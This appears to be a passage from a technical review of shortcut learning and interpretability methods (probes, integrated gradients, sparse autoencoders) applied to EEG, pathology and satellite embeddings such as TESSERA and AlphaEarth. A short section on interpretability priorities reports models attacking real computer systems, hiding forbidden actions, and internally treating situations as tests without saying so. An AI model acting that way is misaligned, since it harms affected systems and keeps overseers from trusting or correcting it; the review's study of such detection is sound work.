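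A network that learns to recognise individuals can make a medical test look far better than it is. An earlier study reported 90% accuracy at detecting stress in its best run, but recordings from the same people appeared in both the training and test data. When Lin and colleagues tested the networks only on new people, accuracy was between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing. Identity can also obscure a real signal. In their main tests on people who were recorded in both conditions, such as rest and mental arithmetic, removing the directions that encoded identity raised accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points.

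A designer could have predicted much of this. Researchers already knew that the broad background of an EEG signal differs between people and is stable over time. It also accounts for much of the signal's variance, and training a network to reconstruct the signal tends to favour features that do. When Lin and colleagues removed the background, a probe's accuracy at identifying people fell by 9 to 19 percentage points for two of the networks. It did not measurably change for the third, REVE, although REVE encoded identity just as strongly. A designer who reasoned from the background would therefore have correctly predicted that all three networks encode identity, but would have been wrong about its source in REVE. REVE differs from the other two in at least five ways, and Lin and colleagues do not claim to know which one matters.

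Networks that analyse scanned tissue encode which medical centre the tissue came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the 200 nearest neighbours of each image. In all but one model, sharing a medical centre affected how close two images were more than sharing a cancer type did. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and two crops of one slide share its stain, so a network trained to match crops can match them by stain, just as it uses colour to match crops of photographs.

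*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so identifying an image's site code also identifies the cancer. Researchers know about this problem but have not eliminated it. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that every encoder it tested on small pieces of slides still had some samples for which differences in preparation, staining or scanning outweighed the biology.

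The first version of TESSERA picked up a recording artefact that can be traced in the satellite records. TESSERA is a network that summarises a year of readings for each ten-metre patch of land, using radar from the Sentinel-1 satellites and optical images from Sentinel-2. When researchers mapped the first version's embeddings as colours, stripes and seams ran across places where the land did not change. Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *TESSERA v2* that many of these lines followed the edges of satellite passes. Some places had many more radar readings than their neighbours, and the embeddings changed where the number of readings did. A program that groups land by its embeddings might therefore put two parts of the same wood in different groups.

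The number of readings is known before training, and Ball and colleagues used it to flag grid cells as high-risk if they lay on the edge of a radar pass and their number of valid readings varied by more than 50. They showed that one flagged cell over London had a sharp seam in the expected place. This is promising, but a count of how many flagged and unflagged cells had seams would be stronger evidence, and they devised the rule only after the stripes had appeared. The second version uses every available reading instead of a fixed 40, and the seams no longer appear in the same regions, although the researchers also made the network larger.

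### Can designers find shortcuts before training?

The best evidence that networks can learn recording artefacts comes from experiments on cameras. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders and found traces of the camera in their embeddings. Even with 95% of each picture blanked out, a probe identified the camera's manufacturer more often than chance. For some encoders it was right over 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

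In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suspected that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with what the pictures show. Football photographs, for example, tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. To test this, they compressed the images in a standard training set with 22 settings and varied how strongly the setting correlated with the image's class. When the two were unrelated, a probe could barely detect the compression setting from the trained network's embeddings. As the correlation increased, the probe did better and the compression interfered more with recognising objects. In a second experiment, they selected captioned photographs to vary how strongly camera settings correlated with the subject, and the interference again tended to grow with the correlation.

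A designer could measure such correlations before training and use them to predict which networks will be more sensitive. But these networks learned from labels or captions, with which the traces could correlate. Ramos and colleagues found that encoders trained without either were generally the least sensitive to image processing, and they suggest that strong random alterations during training help protect against this sensitivity. In the experiments, tying only the compression setting to the classes also made the networks better at encoding resizing and the camera's manufacturer, which a designer who checked each attribute separately would not have expected.

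*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) turns the same idea into a general check. It measures how well an attribute predicts the label (its *utility*) and how well a model can infer the attribute from the recording (its *detectability*). An attribute that scores highly on both is a risk. If the data has no labels, a designer could measure how well the attribute predicts which inputs match. In Arandjelović and Zisserman's data, the timing of the sound would have scored highly. But the check covers only attributes that somebody has listed, and few people would list the position of a sound relative to multiples of 0.04 seconds.

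Even a complete list of features would not settle which ones are shortcuts, because that depends on what the network is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds by the background. This is a shortcut if the designer wants it to recognise the birds' bodies, but not if the designer wants to know their habitat. Similarly, a person's identity is a nuisance in a test for stress but essential in a system that recognises people by their brain activity. The training objective can help a designer predict that a network will encode identity, but not whether a later user will want it to.

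Designers have mostly found shortcuts by examining networks after training. Researchers discovered the stripes in TESSERA's maps and the use of printed text on X-rays in finished networks, and explained them afterwards. Explaining a known shortcut from the objective is much easier than picking it out beforehand from everything else the inputs share. The calculations worked best where researchers already had a candidate, such as the random number or the compression setting.

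The training loss does not reliably reveal shortcuts either. The 0.04-second shortcut improved performance on the training task but made the embeddings worse. Ball and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.18 between the final loss and performance on later tasks across 395 training runs of satellite networks. Designers therefore have to examine the embeddings. Kauffmann and colleagues' method can flag printed text even if nobody has listed text as a risk. But a person still has to recognise that the text is irrelevant, and irrelevant features are harder to recognise in a radar signal than in a photograph.

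## How learned features are found, and how far the methods can be trusted

The numbers in an embedding have no labels to explain what they mean. Researchers can train a probe to detect a property chosen in advance, use feature attribution to trace an output back to parts of the input, or train a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features that nobody has named. Results from all three methods are easy to overinterpret.

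### Probes

For a yes-or-no property, the simplest probe computes a probability *p* from the embedding *z*:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* to labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new recordings, the embedding contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A network may not use a property that a probe can read from its embedding. Suppose one part of a network outputs an embedding of two numbers, one for how many people are in a room and one for whether the lights are on, and the next part sets the heating to twice the first number. A probe can read the state of the lights perfectly, but changing the second number never changes the heating. If the lights are usually on when people are present, the probe may also put some weight on the first number. Shifting the embedding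 in the probe's direction will then change the heating, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network responds to the lights.

A probe can also succeed because the property was obvious in the raw input. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, checked for this in Toto, a network that forecasts measurements used to monitor computer systems, such as response times and disk usage. Engineers call this monitoring observability. The measurements come from software rather than physical sensors, but like sensor readings, they are numbers that nobody has put into words.

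They trained probes to read four properties from Toto's internal activity. For comparison, they trained other models on the same stretches of raw data, and trained probes on a copy of Toto with random weights. They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which shows what guessing can achieve. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect:

| Property | Toto | Best model on raw data | Toto with random weights | Shuffled labels |
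|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate (short or medium interval) | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Domain (application, infrastructure or database) | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

Probes predicted the sampling rate and the type of measurement more accurately from Toto's activity than from the raw data in all five random splits of the dataset. A decision-tree model given 15 summary figures predicted the domain equally well, so the domain score is not good evidence that Toto had learned to identify it. The raw data were far better for counting the parallel series, perhaps because the researchers averaged Toto's activity over those series before probing it.

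Mavani and colleagues then tested whether changing a probe's reading would change the forecast. They used burstiness, a measure of how far the next 64 readings stray from the usual level. In each split, they took 40 stretches of data that were followed by calm and replaced some or all of Toto's last-layer activity with activity from a series that was about to burst. As a control, they did the same with activity from a randomly chosen series.

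In all five splits, the probe's reading usually rose more with the bursty donor than with the random one. But at every level of replacement, the bursty donor gave the burstier forecast for fewer than half the stretches on average. A second forecasting network, MOMENT, showed a similar mismatch between the probe's reading and the forecast error.

The rise in the probe's reading shows only that the probe usually gave the bursty donors higher readings to begin with, because a linear probe's reading of a mixture is the same mixture of its separate readings. The probe was also weak. It explained about 11% of the variation in burstiness, no more than a probe on six simple statistics of the raw data. Toto's random donors may also have differed from the bursty ones in other ways, although the test on MOMENT used matched donors. The experiment shows that a researcher can move a probe's reading as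 intended without getting the expected change in behaviour, but given these limits it doesn't show that Toto makes no use of burstiness. Nobody ran the same test on the sampling rate or the type of measurement, which the probes read much better.

Probes may not transfer to new data. Mavani and colleagues trained a probe to read from the model Toto how closely parallel series move together, then applied it unchanged to electricity, weather and sales data. On average, its predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. A new probe trained on those data might have succeeded, so this failure doesn't necessarily mean that Toto lacks the information.

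### Feature attribution

Feature attribution needs no labelled examples, only a single output number to divide among the parts of the input.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*′. The credit for part *i* of the input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

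The method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*. At each step it measures how sensitive the output *f* is to part *i* of the input. The credit for part *i* is the average of these sensitivities multiplied by the total change in that part. The credits for all the parts add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

The result depends on the baseline. A black image is a common choice for photographs, but black pixels then never receive any credit, even if the network's task is to detect a black cat. Other sensors may have no obvious neutral reading. For a laser scanner, for example, a distance of zero would mean an object touching the scanner.

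*Relevance propagation*, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, instead works backwards through the network one layer at a time. In its basic form, unit *i* receives the relevance

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the unit's activity and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of its connection to unit *j* in the next layer. If two thirds of what unit *j* received came from unit *i*, then two thirds of unit *j*'s relevance goes back to unit *i*. Kauffmann and colleagues used a method of this type when they traced the similarity of X-rays to printed text. It is also one component of a recent tool for reading concepts from the middle layers of language models, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe.

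Both methods show where the credit falls but not what the network detected there. If the credit falls on a dog's ear, the network may be responding to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur.

#### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a machine has two thermometers that have always given the same reading. One network outputs the first reading, and another outputs the average of the two. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and relevance propagation both give these results when each thermometer reads 1:

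| Network | Output | Credit to first sensor | Credit to second sensor | Output if the first sensor fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two networks give identical outputs on every recording ever made, but the attributions credit the sensors differently. Both attributions are correct, because each describes what its network would do if the sensors disagreed. Testing on the recordings could not show a designer which of the two networks they had.

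Training does not settle how to divide the credit between the sensors either. Suppose a network computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and learns to output the temperature. Since the two readings are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. The credit for each sensor therefore depends partly on the random starting weights. A designer who knew the data and the objective could predict every output but not the credit. A small penalty on large weights would make the credit predictable, because it would push both weights towards 0.5.

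A method that gives the same credit to any two networks that agree on all the data would avoid this, but it could not both give ignored sensors no credit and make the credits add up to the output. Suppose a third network outputs the second reading. It agrees with the first network on all the data, so the two must receive the same credit. If ignored sensors get no credit, the second sensor gets none in the first network and the first sensor gets none in the third. Both credits are then zero in both networks, so they can't add up to the output of 1.

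Some versions of Shapley values, another attribution method, have this drawback. They measure how much knowing each reading would help someone predict the output, so they give each thermometer half the credit in all three networks. This describes the data reasonably well, but it would mislead an engineer deciding which thermometer needs a spare.

#### Sanity checks and impossibility results

An attribution method should at least give different results for a trained network and a random one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing an image network's weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output. Simple gradients changed as expected, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, kept highlighting much the same parts of the image after the upper layers had become random. Their pictures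 resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. They looked convincing because people expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a similar fault in several versions of relevance propagation. These versions pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying many matrices with no negative entries. The product of such matrices tends towards one fixed pattern, so the highlighted area hardly depends on which output the researcher asked about.

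A method that passes these checks can still be unreliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and a common form of Shapley values. It proves that, for a wide range of networks, the credits these methods assign can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

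A case with a single input shows why. Completeness requires the credit to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), where *x* is the reading and *x*′ is the baseline, so the function's values between those two points don't affect it. Let the reading be 3 and the baseline 0. The functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 4*x* − *x*² both equal 0 at the baseline and 3 at the reading, so both give the input a credit of 3. But a slightly higher reading would raise *f* and lower *g*. For designers who want to know what happens when a reading rises, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the reading and running the network again.

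### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only properties that someone has named, and attribution does not name any. A sparse autoencoder proposes a list of features by itself. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's embeddings from a small number of active features:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz+b),\qquad \hat z=Da+c$$

$$\mathcal L=\|z-\hat z\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column *j* of *D* is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and *a*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly that feature is active. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the embedding *z*, and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given input. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* most active features.

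The dictionary is usually much larger than the embedding because of the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions. This can work if only a few features are present at once.

#### Splitting, and disagreement between runs

The dictionary's features may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose an embedding has three perpendicular directions of length 1, for "animal", "dog" and "cat". A photograph of a dog activates "animal" and "dog" with a strength of 1 each, and a photograph of a cat activates "animal" and "cat" in the same way. A dictionary with the same three directions needs two active features per photograph, for a total activity of 2. A dictionary with one direction halfway between "animal" and "dog" and another halfway between "animal" and "cat" needs only one active feature, with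 a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the embeddings perfectly, so the penalty on total activity favours the second. The second dictionary has no feature for "animal", although a probe would easily find that property in the embeddings.

As the dictionary grows, a feature often splits into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. One feature for dogs may become separate features for dogs indoors, dogs on leads and puppies. The number of categories a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the dictionary size they chose.

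The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting weights on the same activity from a language model. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The language model was the same each time, so the disagreement came entirely from the autoencoders.

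#### Tests against known features and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each embedding, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these embeddings, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

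When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the embeddings but found almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps exactly *K* features for every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the fourth type found only 43% and the others found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones, so a search for a rare shortcut would probably miss it.

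Nobody has the correct list of features for a real network, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well partly random dictionaries do on these scores, using activity from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which they fixed either the feature directions or the encoder at random values. In a milder version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

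The table shows how much variance each version explained and how well researchers could use it to edit one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris. The two columns come from different designs of sparse autoencoder.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
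| Directions random and fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

A language model also described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the one that stayed near its random start. A third test looked for the single feature that best detected a given concept, and fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as full training. Among more than 70,000 features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

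Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't show whether a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features. The results support this, but the "random" version that did best was only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still move during training to a similarity of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version had plenty of room to learn. The versions with fixed parts were clearly worse at rebuilding and editing. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. Given that baseline, their editing scores of 0.57–0.62 are a long way below 0.73.

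#### Tests against human labels

All of those experiments on real networks used text. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on two image encoders. They used photographs in which people had labelled details such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and checked how closely the photographs that activated a feature matched those with a given label.

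Splitting makes this harder to measure. If one feature is active for 60 of the 100 striped bellies in a collection and another for the remaining 40, and neither is active for anything else, their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57, although together they identify striped bellies perfectly. Klotz and colleagues therefore treated up to three features as a group that counted as active if at least one of them was, which consistently raised the scores. This would not help with one of their own examples, in which one feature detects stripes and another detects bellies, because a striped belly requires both features to be active.

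Even with this allowance, the scores remained well below those of a probe trained on the labels. The encoders' embeddings contained the details, but the sparse autoencoders recovered only some of them as separate features.

They also used an image generator to change one detail at a time, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the features matched to spots switched on and those matched to a plain breast switched off. For the design that keeps *K* features per input, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to about 2,000 features, but the features' response to the edited pictures peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches were probably coincidences or came from features that tracked something that usually accompanies the labelled detail.

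Both of these tests scored a sparse autoencoder with random weights much lower than a trained one. Several established measures did not, and one of them scored the random version higher. This is more encouraging than the results on text, but the comparison was also easier, because Klotz and colleagues left their random autoencoder untrained, while Korznikov and colleagues fixed one part at random and trained the rest.

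Human labels also limit what the tests can detect. A network might have a consistent category that people have never named, and a sparse autoencoder would not score higher for finding it.

### Finding unknown features instead of confirming known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that critics have tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. One large evaluation they discuss tested whether classifiers could detect 113 known properties of text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the original activity. In another evaluation, asking a language model to mention a topic worked better than increasing the matching feature. Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising, because a rebuilt embedding can't contain more information than the original, and someone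 who can name a concept has other ways to look for it.

They recommend sparse autoencoders when the researcher can't name the concept in advance. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on headlines. A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of candidate features, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks. The answer might be a familiar idea, such as surprise, that the researcher had not thought to test.

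This answers the complaint about known concepts well, and it makes disagreement between runs less worrying. If two runs find different features that both predict clicks on new headlines, both are useful. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) provides a similar check for images. Its method learns, without part labels, which features of small image patches make up which features of whole images. Compared with a list of real objects and their parts, such as birds and wings, the links learned by the best version scored an F1 of 0.89, against 0.71 for links found by counting which features occur together.

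But the headline example tells us about headlines and readers, and it works even if the language model never uses the feature. To learn which categories a network uses, a designer still has to change the feature and watch the output. A list of discovered features also can't show that a network is free of shortcuts, because the artificial tests suggest that rare features are the most likely to be missing from the list.

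Someone also has to recognise what each feature responds to. With text, a language model can read examples that activate the feature and write a description. Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to satellite embeddings, where this is harder.

### Do researchers need a second network?

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, now thinks the field turned to sparse autoencoders because of a misreading, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual units in modern networks are mostly understandable without a dictionary. The early image network that seemed to pack unrelated things into the same units had design faults. Fixing them made 99–100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data. In preliminary audits of a language model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of the units examined had one main function,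 often with related offshoots. For example, one unit that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that units in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. If that holds for networks trained on sensor data, researchers could study the units directly and avoid the disagreement that a second network introduces. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Features from partly random dictionaries also received accurate descriptions, which is another reason for caution.

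Two of the largest research teams no longer treat a full explanation of how networks work as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's team used to try to break networks into understandable components and describe how these work together to produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

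Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Investigators also need to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. A complete account has also been hard to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving, although the team does not yet trust them as its main safeguard.

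*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. In tests before the release of one Claude model, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

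The objective does not directly reward true descriptions, so good reconstruction does not guarantee a correct interpretation, just as it does not for a sparse autoencoder. The method is also harder to apply to sensor data. Both copies start from the language model under study, which can already generate text. Because a radar encoder can't, researchers would need to connect it to a separate language model and then check whether the descriptions reflected the radar embeddings or patterns the language model had already learned.

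## What networks trained on real sensors have learned, compared with human categories

A feature learned from radar doesn't come with a description, but people have mapped much of the ground that satellites record, so researchers can compare the places where a feature is active with maps of forests, fields and water. They can do this for almost all land on Earth with TESSERA, the network whose maps showed the edges of satellite passes, and with a Google network called AlphaEarth. Both provide one embedding per year for every ten-metre square. In 2026 several teams compared the two networks' embeddings with human categories.

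### How AlphaEarth and TESSERA learn

Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, describe how Google DeepMind trained AlphaEarth on about 3 billion images. The network receives optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, optical and heat images from Landsat 8 and 9, and radar from Sentinel-1. It summarises them in 64 numbers for each square. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

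$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{a}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i f_i(y_i,y_i') + b\sum_i|u_i\cdot u_i'| + c\,\frac{1-u\cdot u_s}{2} + d\,f_{\text{text}}(u,u_t)$$

In the first term, reconstruction, small decoders use the embedding *u* to rebuild *M* sources of data, and *f*<sub>i</sub> measures the difference between the real data *y*<sub>i</sub> and the rebuilt version. The second term spreads the embeddings of different places apart. The third compares *u* with *u*<sub>s</sub>, the embedding the network produces when some of the images are missing. The last pulls *u* towards *u*<sub>t</sub>, the embedding of a text about the same place.

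AlphaEarth has to reconstruct many things it never receives as input, such as elevation, vegetation height, rainfall and air temperature. One of them is a land-cover map of the United States with 16 classes. AlphaEarth is also trained on text, which comes from Wikipedia articles and records of where people have seen particular species. The text also affected the choice of images, since about 1.2 million of the 5.1 million candidate training sites were places that had such text.

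If AlphaEarth has a feature for cropland, it may have learned the category from the map or the text rather than from the satellite data. Brown and colleagues found that including the map generally improved the embeddings on later mapping tasks, so the map did have some influence.

TESSERA is a cleaner test. Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *TESSERA*, trained it only on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 readings, without label maps or text. It processes one ten-metre square at a time and does not see the neighbouring squares. For each square, the software draws 40 usable readings per satellite at random from the year, then does the same again. The network turns each sample into 128 numbers, and a temporary layer expands these to 16,384 for training. The main part of the loss is

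$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}^2$$

where *C*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation, across many squares, between output *i* for the first sample and output *j* for the second. The first term makes the two samples give the same outputs, and the second stops different outputs from repeating one another.

A designer could use this sampling to partly predict what TESSERA keeps. Suppose Sentinel-2 gets 80 clear readings of a field in one year. If a fire scar shows in eight of them, a random sample of 40 misses it only about 0.3% of the time, so both samples almost always include it. If a flood shows in just one reading, each sample has an even chance of including it, and half the time only one of them does. Encoding the flood would then make the two embeddings differ. The objective therefore favours changes that last for weeks over events that last a day.

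TESSERA still reflects some human choices. Engineers chose the wavelengths that the satellites record, and software removes cloudy readings before training. But the training data had no labels for categories such as forest or field.

### Human categories that classifiers can recover

*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AlphaEarth's embeddings contain the information needed to tell human categories apart, using surveys of 10,383 plots of farmland in Morocco. Surveyors had visited the land, so the labels did not come from satellites. A classifier trained on the embeddings identified four types of land (bare soil, seasonal crops, trees, and trees with crops) with 91% accuracy. It distinguished drip, flood and sprinkler irrigation from rain-fed farming with 85% accuracy. The best classifiers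 trained on the satellites' measurements over time reached 93% and 87% on the same two tasks.

These figures may be somewhat high, because randomly splitting the data could put neighbouring fields in both the training and test sets. Classifiers with similar accuracy can also disagree about where a category ends. When the researchers mapped a whole area, the classifiers were 85–86% accurate, but the one using AlphaEarth marked 30% of the area as tree cover, while one using the satellites' plain reflectance measurements marked 15%.

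In a much larger study, *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Guthrie and colleagues (2026) examined how many of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers, or dimensions, a classifier needs. They ran more than 130,000 tests with WorldCover, a global map with 11 classes of land cover. In each test, they trained a classifier to separate one class from all the others within a small rectangle of land somewhere in the world. They ranked the dimensions by how much the classifier relied on them, then retrained it on the top dimension alone, the top two, and so on up to 30.

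Depending on the land-cover class, between 2 and 12 dimensions were enough to reach 98% of the performance with all 64. Water needed 2, mangroves 4, built-up land 5, tree cover 6, wetland 7 and cropland 8. Bare ground and grassland each needed 10, while shrubland and the moss or lichen class each needed 12. Of the 64 dimensions, 20 were on the shortlist for only one class and 23 were on the shortlists for several. The other 21 were on none, so they may encode something other than land cover.

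This result means that a few dimensions are enough in any one place, but they need not be the same few everywhere. The study assigns one dimension, A64, to water alone, yet A64 was among the two most important dimensions in only 14% of the tests on water. That is well above the 3% expected if all dimensions were equally likely to be in the top two, but in most places the classifier relied mainly on others, so the result does not show that AlphaEarth has a dimension for water.

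The names that Benavides-Martínez and colleagues give to the shared dimensions need similar caution. They looked at the list of classes that each dimension helps to identify, then looked for a trait those classes had in common. One dimension helps to identify both mangroves and moss or lichen, and they interpret it as "extreme conditions", since mangroves tolerate salt and lichens tolerate cold or drought. The network might have formed such a category, but a person could find a link between almost any two kinds of land cover, and nobody has tested whether this dimension responds to other plants in harsh places.

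The source of the labels matters too. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues point out that AlphaEarth was not trained on WorldCover. However, WorldCover's makers used data from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, which AlphaEarth also uses, and AlphaEarth was trained on the American land-cover map. The Moroccan surveys are better evidence on this point, although they cover fewer categories.

### Links to physical measurements

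Other researchers compared the dimensions with measurements such as temperature and soil moisture. In Morocco, El Moussaoui and colleagues found that one dimension had a rank correlation of 0.72–0.73 with a standard index of how green the vegetation is. Another had a correlation of −0.72 with an index of the vegetation's water content, and a third had a correlation of 0.71 with the strength of a radar signal. All three quantities come from the kinds of image that AlphaEarth receives, so we would expect the embeddings to contain them. It is more surprising that single dimensions track them so well, because nothing in the loss requires a dimension to have a simple meaning.

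*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) builds on an earlier study by Rahman of 12.1 million embeddings from the mainland United States. That study linked individual embedding dimensions to 26 environmental variables. Models using all 64 dimensions explained more than 90% of the variation in 14 of these variables, and about 97% for temperature and elevation. The models were only slightly less accurate when tested on separate blocks of land.

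AlphaEarth was trained to reconstruct elevation and air temperature, so a designer would have expected its high scores on both. The scores show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that any network trained on satellite images would learn to represent elevation.

### Comparing sparse features with twenty kinds of concept

A classifier can find a human category in an embedding even if no single feature corresponds to it. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) looked for single features that do correspond to human categories. They sampled 210,000 patches of land around the world, each 640 metres across, and used about half of them to train sparse autoencoders on the AlphaEarth and TESSERA embeddings for 2024. Their main autoencoders had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active for each ten-metre square. They tested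 the features on another 100,000 patches.

Benson and colleagues took their human categories from 14 existing maps of land cover, roads, land use, soils, landforms and more. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water, forest, cropland and ridge. For each feature and class they calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that the feature is more active on a random square from the class than on a random square from elsewhere, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also counted features that mark a class by being less active on it. They called a feature "aligned" with a group if it scored at least 0.65 on any class in the group.

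A typical dimension of the original AlphaEarth embedding was aligned with 12 of the 20 groups. In one version of the sparse autoencoder, 672 features could distinguish at least one class slightly better than chance. Of these, 80% were aligned with no group, 8% with one and 12% with more than one.

These figures suggest two exciting conclusions. The 8% might be clean human concepts that the sparse autoencoder had untangled, and the 80% might be categories for which people have no words. A control experiment supports neither conclusion. Like Korznikov and colleagues, Benson and colleagues trained a version with fixed random feature directions, and its features were just as specific:

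| Embedding | Sparse autoencoder | Features counted | Aligned with at most one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | Matryoshka | 672 | 88% |
| AlphaEarth | BatchTopK | 973 | 94% |
| AlphaEarth | Fixed random directions | 974 | 89% |
| TESSERA | Matryoshka | 945 | 93% |
| TESSERA | Fixed random directions | 1,004 | 97% |

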